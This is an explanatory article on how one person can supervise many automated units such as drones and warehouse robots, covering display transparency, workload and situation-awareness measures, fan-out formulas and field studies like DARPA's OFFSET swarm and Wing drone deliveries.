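# Information overload and transparency when one person supervises many automated units

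## What does a supervisor of many automated units need to know?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated machines, monitors them and intervenes when necessary, instead of steering them by hand. Each machine, or unit, may be a drone, ship, driverless vehicle, warehouse robot or software agent. The supervisor also plans the work, instructs the units, diagnoses faults and learns from what happened. A supervisor of many units does most of this through a screen, so someone has to decide what information it shows.

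*Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated warehouse in which hundreds of robots move heavy objects. A robot may drop its load, break down or carry off the wrong object, and several people deal with these problems together. If one person instead supervised 300 robots, a screen that lit up only when a robot stopped would catch the breakdowns. It would miss the wrong objects, because a robot carrying the wrong object keeps moving normally.

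A screen that lists everything does no better. Suppose it gives five facts about each robot (position, load, destination, battery charge, next move) and the supervisor needs one second to read each fact. Reading the entries for all 300 robots then takes 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes. If a robot drops its crate just after the supervisor reads that robot's entry, the crate can block an aisle for nearly 25 minutes before the supervisor sees the entry again. This is information overload, in which more information arrives than a person can process in the time available, and performance falls. The opposite hazard is underload, in which the supervisor has so little to do that attention drifts.

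Designers can limit what the screen shows to avoid overloading the supervisor, but Patel and colleagues note that this conflicts with the intuition that more information makes a system easier to understand.

### Awareness, workload and trust

The warehouse supervisor needs situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At the first level, the supervisor notices that a robot has stopped in aisle six. At the second, she understands that a fallen crate is blocking the aisle and that the aisle feeds the loading dock. At the third, she foresees that the dock will run out of goods in ten minutes.

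Researchers still disagree about whether "situation awareness" refers to anything distinct. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, describe the objection that the term is only a label for assorted cognitive processes, and the view that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and tools rather than to one person. Even so, all 14 systematic reviews they compared refer to Endsley's three levels, as do most experiments on supervision.

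Mental workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, is less closely linked to awareness in practice than in theory. In theory, both draw on the same pool of attention, which is the starting assumption of *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026). In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task for a space station. Awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, but for half of the participants it was correlated with only one of the two workload measures (their own ratings or their performance on a secondary task), and for 30% it was correlated with neither. We therefore cannot infer how aware a supervisor was from workload alone.

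The supervisor also has to decide when to trust the automation. Trust is calibrated when it matches the automation's reliability, but it can be too high or too low. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. The crew's error was misuse, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described as overreliance on automation, and the mill operators' error was disuse. Misuse often goes with complacency, which means checking the automation less than its reliability warrants.

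*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines misuse and disuse in a way that lets experimenters count them. Accepting the automation's recommendation when it is right is proper use, and overriding it when it is wrong is proper disuse. Misuse is accepting a wrong recommendation, and disuse is overriding a right one. The paper adds a case in which the supervisor correctly distrusts a recommendation but replaces it with something that is also wrong.

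A good display therefore does not have to increase people's trust in the automation. If it reveals that the automation is unreliable, trust should fall.

### Two senses of transparency

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls them "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". Seeing through automation means not noticing it. For example, an engineer building a remote-controlled robot arm wants fast links, good feedback and an immersive display, so that the operator can handle a distant object as if no machine stood in between. Seeing into automation means being shown what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

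A supervisor who cannot follow what the automated units are doing has little basis for deciding when to take over. Nobody steers the units by hand, so there is no feeling of direct control to preserve. From here on, transparency means how well a display shows the supervisor what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

### The SAT model

Experimenters most often design such displays with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of what a person knows about a situation to specify what a display should reveal about an "agent", which may be a robot or planning software.

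The following display is for a single drone on its way to photograph a damaged bridge. It combines design ideas that Chen and colleagues suggest for unmanned vehicles, many of which come from the designers Kilgore and Voshell. Nobody tested these ideas together in this form.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. The supervisor sees a map with the drone's position and a dashed line for its proposed route, which turns solid once the supervisor confirms the plan. The goal, speed, altitude and remaining fuel appear beside the map. The fuel is drawn as a portion of a full tank so that the supervisor does not have to interpret a number.

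Level 2 is the reasoning behind the plan and the constraints on it. An outlined no-fly zone on the map shows why the route to the bridge bends. A grid of small blocks represents the fuel tank, with a colour for each stage of the plan and a red line at the level where the drone must refuel. If the supervisor considers a detour that would take the fuel below that level, the blocks below the line turn red. If the radio link fails, a red X with the time marks where contact ended, and a new dashed line shows the route the drone is programmed to follow.

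Level 3 is the projected outcome and its uncertainty. The display shows how long the drone will need to finish, the chance that it will get its photographs, and a band around the route that is wider where the forecast is less certain. A colour code rates the information behind the plan, so a weather report several hours old appears in red. Chen and colleagues advise designers to consider ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities, which people tend to misread, but they acknowledge that research on how to show uncertainty is far from settled.

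Chen and colleagues held that a display may not need all three levels to be transparent, although in Endsley's account awareness builds up from one level to the next. A supervisor with seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its likely result (levels 1 and 3), not the reasoning. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper on the model, accordingly treats the levels as independent.

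Chen and colleagues also expected workload to rise with transparency, because more information means more to read and process. They thought good design could offset part of this increase, for instance if the software calculates the odds of success for the supervisor or if one graphic combines several readings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that workload might instead fall, because judging an automated system may take less effort when the supervisor can see the relevant facts and doesn't have to infer them.

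An experiment with one unit gives some support to the more hopeful expectation. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that Selkowitz and colleagues asked people to watch a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robotic mule, a small ground robot that carries supplies for a squad. Each person used four displays. The sparsest showed level 1 only, and the others added the robot's reasoning, then its projections, then the uncertainty in its information. Workload did not differ among the four. But each participant had only one robot, so the result does not show that workload would stay level for a supervisor of thirty drones, who would have thirty maps, thirty fuel grids and thirty forecasts.

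### Measuring workload and awareness

Since nobody can observe workload or awareness directly, the findings depend on how researchers measure them. For workload the usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart of the US space agency NASA developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of the six factors and pick, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a factor, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the overall score is

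(sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

Suppose a supervisor rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted ratings add up to 970, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 65.

*Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* points out that a rating given after a task misses fluctuations during the task. The NASA manual reports that people who rated their workload afterwards, while watching a replay, gave much the same ratings as they had during the task. Poor memory may therefore be a smaller problem than reliance on a single score, which for a half-hour session can hide the two minutes in which five drones needed help at once.

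Eye trackers continuously record where a person looks, for how long, and how wide the pupils are. According to Moens and colleagues, how often and how long people look at something tend to correlate with other measures of awareness, while pupil size and blinking do not. But only four of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT, a question-based test of awareness, or one of its variants found a significant correlation. Eye movements also change with workload and emotion. Eye tracking captures only the first level of awareness, because a supervisor may look at a warning without understanding what it means.

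The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know about a situation by freezing a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanking the screens and asking them questions. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues used a version of it in a military planning exercise (*Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*). They asked participants where the armoured vehicles were (perception), which areas would be hardest to evacuate (comprehension) and which routes to the target were possible (projection). The score is the number of answers that match the true state of the simulation.

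The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks people to judge their own awareness once the task is over. They rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7, among them how complex the situation was, how much mental capacity they had to spare and how good their information was. The ratings form three totals, for understanding (U), demands on attention (D) and the supply of attention (S), and the score is

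U − (D − S).

In the planning exercise the average totals were 13.5, 13.9 and 20.15, so the average score was 19.75.

SAGAT and SART often give different results. In an exercise by Salmon and colleagues, 20 students marked features and events, such as barricades and fires, on a map. Students with higher SAGAT scores marked the map more accurately, with a correlation of 0.66, but SART scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy or with SAGAT scores. The sample was small, but Moens and colleagues also found that most studies report no significant correlation between SART and tests like SAGAT.

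SART's formula partly explains this, because it subtracts the demands of the task. A harder task lowers the score even if the person understands the situation just as well. Something close to this happened in *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, where pilots in a flight simulator took on a second task and their average SART score dropped from 21.5 to 18.0. Their ratings of demand rose by more than four points, while their ratings of understanding did not change significantly. Self-ratings also reflect confidence, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness as good whether or not it was. A supervisor who never noticed the fallen crate also has no reason to give a low rating.

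SAGAT has the better record. In an analysis cited by Moens and colleagues, it detected a difference in awareness between conditions in 85.5% of the 152 studies where theory predicted one, and in 94% of the 64 studies that applied the method as intended. However, reviews disagree about whether its freezes disturb the performance they interrupt, and a real drone cannot be frozen in flight. When a study reports that a display improved awareness, it matters whether people knew more or only felt that they did.

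### The trade-off as a question for experiments

Researchers can use these measures to study the designer's dilemma by giving people the same task with displays that differ only in how much they reveal, then comparing SAGAT answers, workload ratings and the rates of misuse and disuse. The added information is worth showing if people know more and decide better at the same workload, but not if workload climbs and they start to overlook failures. Repeating the comparison with four, eight and sixteen units would show whether the result depends on the number of units. Fan-out, an estimate of how many units one person can handle, is also meant to capture the effect of that number.

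Few experiments vary both the number of units and how much the display reveals about each one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls the evidence on transparency promising but incomplete, since transparency tends to improve awareness and performance but some designs add to the supervisor's mental demands. The question is how much a display can reveal about each unit before the extra demand on attention outweighs the gain in understanding, and how much that limit changes as the number of units grows.

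## How much attention does each added unit cost?

Suppose a delivery robot can run for 60 seconds before it needs help, and its supervisor takes 10 seconds to help it. During those 60 seconds she can help six other robots, so she can manage seven in all. This estimate is called fan-out. It also gives the share of the supervisor's time that each unit takes, in this case a seventh.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the observation that a robot does worse the longer its user ignores it. A simple robot that has orders to drive north makes good progress until it meets a tree, and then stands still until someone gives it a new direction. Once the user has chosen the lowest performance she will accept, the time the robot takes to sink to that level is its neglect time (NT). The time she needs to get it working properly again is its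 interaction time (IT). A robot that alternates between the two takes up this share of her time:

IT ÷ (IT + NT)

For the delivery robot the share is 10 ÷ 70, or one seventh. Seven such robots fill the supervisor's time completely, so fan-out (FO) is the share turned upside down:

FO = (IT + NT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues reach the same formula by counting robots. NT ÷ IT is the number of other robots a person can help while the original robot runs unattended, and the 1 is the original robot. They extend the idea to teams of unlike robots by checking whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to help all the others. Suppose four robots each need 10 seconds of help. Three can run unattended for 60 seconds, but the fourth can run for only 20. The team fails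 the test because helping the first three takes 30 seconds. The test is stricter than necessary, since the supervisor could help the fourth robot twice in every round.

Neglect time depends on the supervisor's standards as well as on the robot. Crandall and colleagues had 40 people guide simulated robots through mazes while arithmetic problems and a second robot distracted them. After 30 seconds alone, robots that followed a series of waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity, while robots with instructions only for the next junction had almost stopped making progress. A supervisor who accepted 40% could leave a waypoint robot alone for 30 seconds, but one who wanted 60% would have to return sooner.

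A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its destination, so its user can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done. A more autonomous robot may need instructions that take so long to write that its autonomy saves the user no time.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it. They had found that users stepped in earlier than they had to, because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get round an obstacle. Fan-out then becomes activity time ÷ interaction time. The result matches the earlier formula if the robot keeps working while the user deals with it, and is one unit lower if the robot stands still during that time.

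To test the formula, Olsen and Wood held races in which each participant used 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. It was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles and 5.1 for robots that planned a way around them. All the robots had the same controls, so each interaction should have taken the same effort. The effort values that Olsen and Wood computed from the formula did not differ significantly between the three types of robot.

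The researchers then halved the height and width of the display in pixels, which forced people to scroll. The computed effort rose by 25% to 46%, and the average number of planning robots in motion fell from 5.1 to 4.0. The robots were as capable as before, but the smaller display reduced each participant's working team by more than a fifth on average.

Interaction time probably also grows with the number of units, although the formula treats it as constant. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into commands. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and Olsen and Goodrich expect understanding to take longer too. In another set of races by Olsen and Wood, the computed effort was 39% higher when people kept 4.4 bouncing robots moving than when they kept 1.6 moving. The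 robots' speed also differed between these races, so the number of robots may not fully explain the increase.

If each extra delivery robot added even half a second of searching to the 10-second interaction, the supervisor could manage only five. With six robots, each interaction would take 12.5 seconds, so helping the other five would take 62.5 seconds, more than the 60 she has.

### Units that have to wait

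A robot in trouble may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because she has not noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each delivery robot waits an average of 10 seconds for help, fan-out falls from seven to four.

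Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves. Participants replanned routes when something unexpected happened, and with most versions of the software they also gave the commands to arm and fire. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue for the participant's attention, but an average of 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

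Including these waits lowered the predicted capacity in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop was with the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. When a drone needed help and the participant was doing nothing, Cummings and Mitchell inferred that the problem had gone unnoticed, but some of those participants may have been reading or thinking. They offer the corrected formula as an upper limit on how many units a person could control, not as a prediction.

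If unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting, making a stranded drone conspicuous on the display helps more than making each interaction a little faster. However, extra information can lengthen the waits. One version of the software highlighted periods when several drones would need the participant at once and suggested changes to the schedule. Participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected drones that needed them at that moment.

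### Looking often enough

Fan-out accounts for the time a supervisor spends on units that need help, but she also has to check the other units to know that they are doing well. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom*, described a person monitoring many instruments as sampling them in turn, because the eyes can fixate on only one place at a time.

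Senders's model takes the number of looks from the sampling theorem of communications engineering. To reconstruct a fluctuating signal, an observer has to sample it at least twice during each cycle of its fastest fluctuation. If a gauge's fastest cycle takes 20 seconds, she has to look at least every 10 seconds. A drone's battery charge changes slowly and needs few looks, while its distance from a nearby wall may need one every second or two. The length of a look depends on how precisely she has to read the instrument. For each instrument, the number of looks per second multiplied by the seconds per look gives the fraction of her time it requires. If the fractions add up to more than 1, she cannot keep up, however well she organises her work.

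People follow this model only roughly. In experiments they looked more often at faster instruments, as it predicts, but they tended to check slow instruments more often than necessary and fast ones less often than they should have. A supervisor may also need to look less often than the theorem requires, because she rarely has to reconstruct the whole signal. With a battery, for example, she only has to know that the charge will stay above a certain level until she looks again.

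A drone pilot in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of fleets of up to 15 simulated drones, described much the same routine of checking things in turn: "I have to keep switching, like, mentally, going through a checklist."

People can follow only a few moving objects at once without looking at each in turn. In *Tracking multiple independent targets* (1988), Pylyshyn and Storm showed people ten identical crosses, marked up to five as targets and then set all ten moving unpredictably. Accuracy fell as the number of targets rose, but people could still follow five reasonably well. In *How many objects can you track?* (2007), Alvarez and Franconeri found that the limit depends on speed. People could follow up to eight objects if they moved slowly, but only one at the highest speeds.

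These limits do not cap the number of units a person can supervise. The objects in the experiments looked alike, so anyone who lost track of a target could not find it again, whereas a drone on a supervisor's map has a label. But a supervisor can continuously follow the positions of only a handful of drones. To learn where the others are, or how much fuel any drone has and what it will do next, she has to look at each one separately.

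### When an explanation pays for itself

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. A supervisor has 20 units and has to look at each for 1.5 seconds every 40 seconds. One round of looks takes 30 seconds, or 75% of her time. A designer adds a line to the display for each unit, explaining why it is doing what it does, and each line takes one second to read. A round now takes 50 seconds, or 125% of the time she has. If the explanations let her look at each unit half as often, she needs 50 seconds out of every 80, or 62.5% of her time.

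| Length of each look | Time between looks at the same unit | Share of the supervisor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 40 seconds | 75% |
| 2.5 seconds | 40 seconds | 125% |
| 2.5 seconds | 50 seconds | 100% |
| 2.5 seconds | 67 seconds | 75% |
| 2.5 seconds | 80 seconds | 62.5% |

The explanation pays for itself only if the interval between looks grows by a larger factor than the look itself:

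new interval ÷ old interval > new look ÷ old look

Here the look grows from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, a factor of 1.67, so the interval between looks at each unit has to grow from 40 seconds to more than 67. This requirement is the same for any number of units, but the time lost by not meeting it grows with the number. If the interval stays at 40 seconds, the extra second takes 2.5% of the supervisor's time with one unit, which she will hardly notice, and 50% with 20 units.

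The extra line might also save her time on interventions rather than on looks. At one look every 40 seconds, reading it takes 30 seconds per unit over 20 minutes. If it shortens or prevents enough interventions to save more than that, it is worth reading even if she looks as often as before. She would also spend less time on the line if she read it only when something seemed odd. Reading it on one look in four would raise her load from 75% to 87.5%, rather than to 125%.

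If the supervisor looks at each unit half as often, the average delay before she next looks at one that has failed without warning at a random moment doubles from 20 to 40 seconds. She can accept longer gaps if the explanation helps her predict the next 80 seconds, for instance if it shows that the drone will fly straight over open water. If the explanation is merely reassuring, she saves the same amount of time, but only by becoming complacent.

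Even 75% may be too much. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance deteriorated significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that level with the explanation included in every look, the supervisor in the example would have to lengthen the interval to about 71 seconds.

### Units that share a space

The budget charges every unit the same amount, as if each worked in a field of its own. If the units share a space, the supervisor may also have to prevent any two of them from colliding or blocking each other. Among *n* units the number of pairs is

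n(n − 1) ÷ 2

which gives 45 pairs for 10 units and 190 for 20. Each new unit forms a pair with every unit already there, so the eleventh unit adds 10 pairs and the twenty-first adds 20.

The number of pairs grows quadratically, so doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of pairs. People sometimes call this growth exponential, but under exponential growth each added unit would increase the total by the same percentage. Here the percentage shrinks, from 22% for the eleventh unit to 11% for the twenty-first.

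Quadratic growth is still enough to overwhelm a supervisor. Suppose each pair of units conflicts once every ten hours and she needs 30 seconds to resolve each conflict. With 10 units, she spends a little over two minutes of every hour on conflicts. With 20, she spends nine and a half minutes, and with 40, she spends 39.

Each pair of units is a possible conflict, but many of these conflicts never occur. Two drones at opposite ends of a city, for example, will not collide. If the area grows at the same rate as the fleet, each drone has about as many neighbours as before, so conflicts increase only in proportion to the number of drones. The units may also avoid each other automatically, so the supervisor handles only the cases where that fails.

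Fan-out doesn't account for conflicts of this kind because it assumes that units are independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and none affects how well another performs. Olsen and Wood's robots got in each other's way when they all started in one corner of the maze. The space was too crowded to get many of them moving, and fan-out was low until Olsen and Wood spread the robots around the edge.

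Dependence between units can also reduce the attention they need. Crandall and colleagues measured neglect and interaction times with one group of people, used them to predict how long a team of three robots would take to collect nine goals, and had 24 other people do the task. The predictions were close overall, but in the more complex mazes, people with the simpler robots finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so they stationed the robots in different parts of the maze and ignored those with no goal nearby. Units that coordinate among themselves need even less attention, because a supervisor can give one order to a whole group. In a field exercise, one person did this with a swarm of about 100 robots.

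### Uneven demand, switching and the senses

Averages make a supervisor's work look steadier than it is. Suppose each of 20 units needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. On average one unit needs help, but about a quarter of the time two or more need it at once. Real problems also tend to arrive together, because a storm or a lost radio link can affect a whole fleet. *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Hooey, Kaber and colleagues, 2017) describes the workload of people who operate highly automated vehicles as a series of peaks and valleys, with overload and underload at the extremes.

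Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, treat the supervisor as a server with a queue, like a shop with a single cashier. In the simplest model of such a queue, problems arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to solve. If the supervisor is busy for a fraction *b* of the time, the average wait before she turns to a problem is

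b ÷ (1 − b) × average time per problem

If a problem takes the supervisor 20 seconds on average, the wait is 20 seconds when she is busy half the time, 60 seconds when she is busy 75% of the time, and 180 seconds when she is busy 90% of the time. An extra unit therefore lengthens the wait far more when she is busy than when she has time to spare, even if it needs only as much help as the others.

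The simple form of fan-out also has no separate term for switching between units. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reviews an experiment by Squire and colleagues in which switching between tasks slowed people's responses by several seconds. It also describes a study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people monitoring an air vehicle and a ground vehicle often missed changes on a map, including changes that occurred while they shifted attention between the vehicles. Crandall and colleagues do include the switch in their measured interaction times, and note that a robot's performance may keep falling while the person works out what it is doing.

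In the example with 20 units, one second of reorientation at every look would take as much time as the explanation did, and would also raise the supervisor's load to 125%. An explanation that takes one second to read but saves two seconds of working out what a unit is doing would therefore reduce her load, even if she looks just as often.

The sampling model also assumes that all information competes for a single channel of attention. This is nearly true of information on screens. According to *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, Murray found in 1994 that people's reaction times in a search task rose linearly with the number of displays they monitored, and almost doubled when a second display was added. But a supervisor can hear an alarm or feel a vibration while her eyes are on something else. She can learn from such a signal where to look next without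 checking each unit in turn, though she still has to look at the unit to understand what is wrong.

Supervisors change the way they work as the fleet grows, so the attention each added unit takes also changes. Xu and colleagues used fan-out to estimate a suitable fleet size, then had six experienced drone pilots supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. They paused the simulation to ask questions, as in SAGAT. The average score for awareness of the drones' status fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10, but only to 0.61 with 15. Awareness of the mission's progress fell only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.71 and then 0.70. Workload ratings on a 10-point scale rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3. The sample is small and the scores varied widely, but the pilots' accounts suggest why awareness of the drones' status fell more between 5 and 10 drones than between 10 and 15. The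 pilots often steered or rerouted individual drones when they had 5, but left more to the automation when they had 15. One pilot explained that with a large fleet he no longer tried to optimise the inspection and only kept the drones safe.

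## How many units have people actually supervised?

In experiments and field exercises, single supervisors have managed from two or three units to about a hundred. Supervisors managed only a few when they had to work with each unit's camera, and many more when they gave orders to whole groups or watched machines that rarely needed an order.

### A swarm of about 100 robots

The figure of 100 comes from OFFSET, a swarm robotics programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the programme's last field exercise, held in November 2021 at a US Army site for urban combat training. One person at a time commanded a swarm of small drones and ground robots that gathered information around the site and looked for a target. This swarm commander worked in a room with no view of the robots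 and followed them in a virtual-reality model of the site.

The commander mostly gave orders to groups of robots. An order, which the team called a tactic, might be to survey the outside of a building. Software then picked nearby robots with the right cameras, and the robots planned their own routes and returned when their batteries ran low. The team also prepared mission plans in advance, so the commander could start several tactics with one signal. Other people changed batteries, acted as safety spotters and looked after the hardware.

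The total of 100 includes simulated robots. On 16 November, the commander deployed 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander went on to deploy 103 different vehicles, real and simulated. These totals count every vehicle that took part, not how many were active at once. Two commanders shared the work in the largest deployment, which had 140 real vehicles in the launch area.

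To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing and posture with a chest strap, their speech with a microphone, and noise with a meter on the table. Every five seconds, software turned these signals into estimates of cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload, then combined them into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload the researchers used an average value from a model of another task, in which a person supervises a single aircraft.

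Adams and colleagues write that the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently", but also that only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates counted as overload. The two statements are compatible. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts with data, but it rarely lasted long. There were 377 overload estimates, which at one every five seconds add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. (They make up 3.1% of all usable estimates. The published 3.2% matches 377 divided by the 11,804 estimates in the normal range.)

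Although the overall percentage was low, some periods were demanding. Important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift on 16 November, and 16% of the estimates from that period were in the overload range. The longest continuous overload came the next day and lasted four and a quarter minutes. The communications network had failed, and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles while the system kept malfunctioning, so a large swarm was not the cause.

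The commanders' accounts also suggest causes of overload other than the number of vehicles. One commander felt "red lined" when the automatic allocation was untrustworthy and they had to choose every vehicle by hand. The software did not distinguish between real and simulated vehicles, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety spotters.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years, so their results are weak evidence of how other people would cope. Missions, weather and the number of vehicles all changed from shift to shift, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of swarm size. A fixed value for visual workload cannot show when a commander had too much to look at. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, so some of the recorded overload may have reflected nervousness. The researchers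 did not test situation awareness, and a commander with a comfortable workload could still have missed much of what the swarm was doing.

### Up to 100 delivery drones

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a study with the drone delivery company Wing, did vary the number of units. Pilots supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth in two one-hour sessions, with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air in the first and 80 to 100 in the second. In both sessions, crewed aircraft came near the drones and the weather turned bad.

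Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions and generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots' awareness was good to very good throughout. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones impair a pilot's performance, but the design does not support such a strong claim. Only six pilots contributed data on the larger fleet, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference. All six supervised the larger fleet after an hour of practice with the smaller one. The awareness questions covered what the pilots understood and expected, but not what they had noticed.

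Where the pilots looked suggests why the number of drones may have mattered so little. They looked most at the display of other air traffic and next most at Wing's own display. The drones flew their routes and handled most unexpected events without help. The pilot's job was to spot an approaching aircraft or a change in the weather and decide whether to pause operations. A storm calls for one such decision whether 25 or 100 drones are in the air. Fan-out, by contrast, assumes that every unit needs its own share of the supervisor's time.

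The law can limit a person to fewer units than they could attend to. ASSURE (2021), a research alliance for drone safety, noted that a US rule prohibited one person from operating several aircraft at once, which held back uses such as package delivery and infrastructure inspection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this rule, and Adams and colleagues hoped that data like theirs would show the FAA how far operations can safely grow. They thought many organisations focus too much on the number of drones per pilot, and that other features of the task probably predict performance better. They planned a second phase to test some of these features, such as the size of the area and the variety of its geography.

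### Three cameras or fifteen health reports

Four simulator studies with experienced military operators show how much the number of units one person can supervise depends on the job. In the first, reported in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), five operators monitored the technical health of drones. At first they compared 13 readings for each drone with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone. With five drones to check, they could not imagine adding a sixth.

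The researchers then improved the display. When the screen showed all the drones together and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, a check took two minutes. Operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, even with ten drones. In a later version, each drone had a single status icon on a map, and an alert appeared if it left its route. Operators could then supervise 15 to 17 drones and noticed a drone off its route after five seconds instead of three minutes.

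The last version added graphs of how each reading had changed over time, which operators could open with a click. Operators then found the source of a fault in less than five minutes in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But they could supervise only ten drones, because they spent more time investigating faults. The same five people used every version, so practice may explain some of the improvement between versions, but it cannot explain the drop in the number of drones they could supervise.

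Working with video was much harder. In the second study, ten operators tried to keep a moving vehicle in view, using either one drone or a pair in which they controlled one drone and the other positioned itself automatically. They kept the vehicle locked in view 42% of the time with the pair, compared with 31% with the single drone. The operators then had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended. The tasks also differed between the two tests, so the third drone alone may not explain the failure.

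Another study, of slow ground vehicles patrolling a border fence, separated the number of units from the number of jobs. When one person drove a vehicle and a second watched the fence, the watcher missed 2% of hazards and took three seconds to identify one. Three other people, each doing both jobs alone, missed 5% and took nine seconds. When the same three watched the cameras of five vehicles without driving, they missed 3% and took 4.5 seconds on average. They found it easier to do one job for five vehicles than two jobs for one vehicle.

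Porat and colleagues conclude from all four studies that an experienced operator can monitor the health of up to 15 drones but can control the missions and cameras of no more than three.

### One supervisor or a team

If one person can supervise at most three drones, an obvious solution is to add people. In the remaining study, Porat and colleagues compared single operators with teams that had one member per drone. Both had to report vehicles entering and leaving a building and follow the suspicious ones. Some single operators had software aids that could, for example, make one drone follow another or move a camera through a list of points.

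| Who supervised | Vehicle exits missed | Vehicles reported more than once | Time for the mission to stabilise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, two drones | 2% | 5% | 6 minutes |
| One person with aids, two drones | 3% | 5% | 2 minutes |
| Two people, two drones | 2% | 15% | 10 minutes |
| One person with aids, three drones | 3% | 8% | 3.5 minutes |
| Three people, three drones | 1% | 25% | 13 minutes |

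With two drones, the second person brought no clear benefit. The teams described the mission as calm to the point of boredom, while single operators found it challenging but not overloading. With three drones, the teams missed fewer vehicles than single operators did, but team members often reported vehicles that a colleague had already reported. The single operators had aids that the teams lacked, so the comparison probably understates what a well-equipped team could do.

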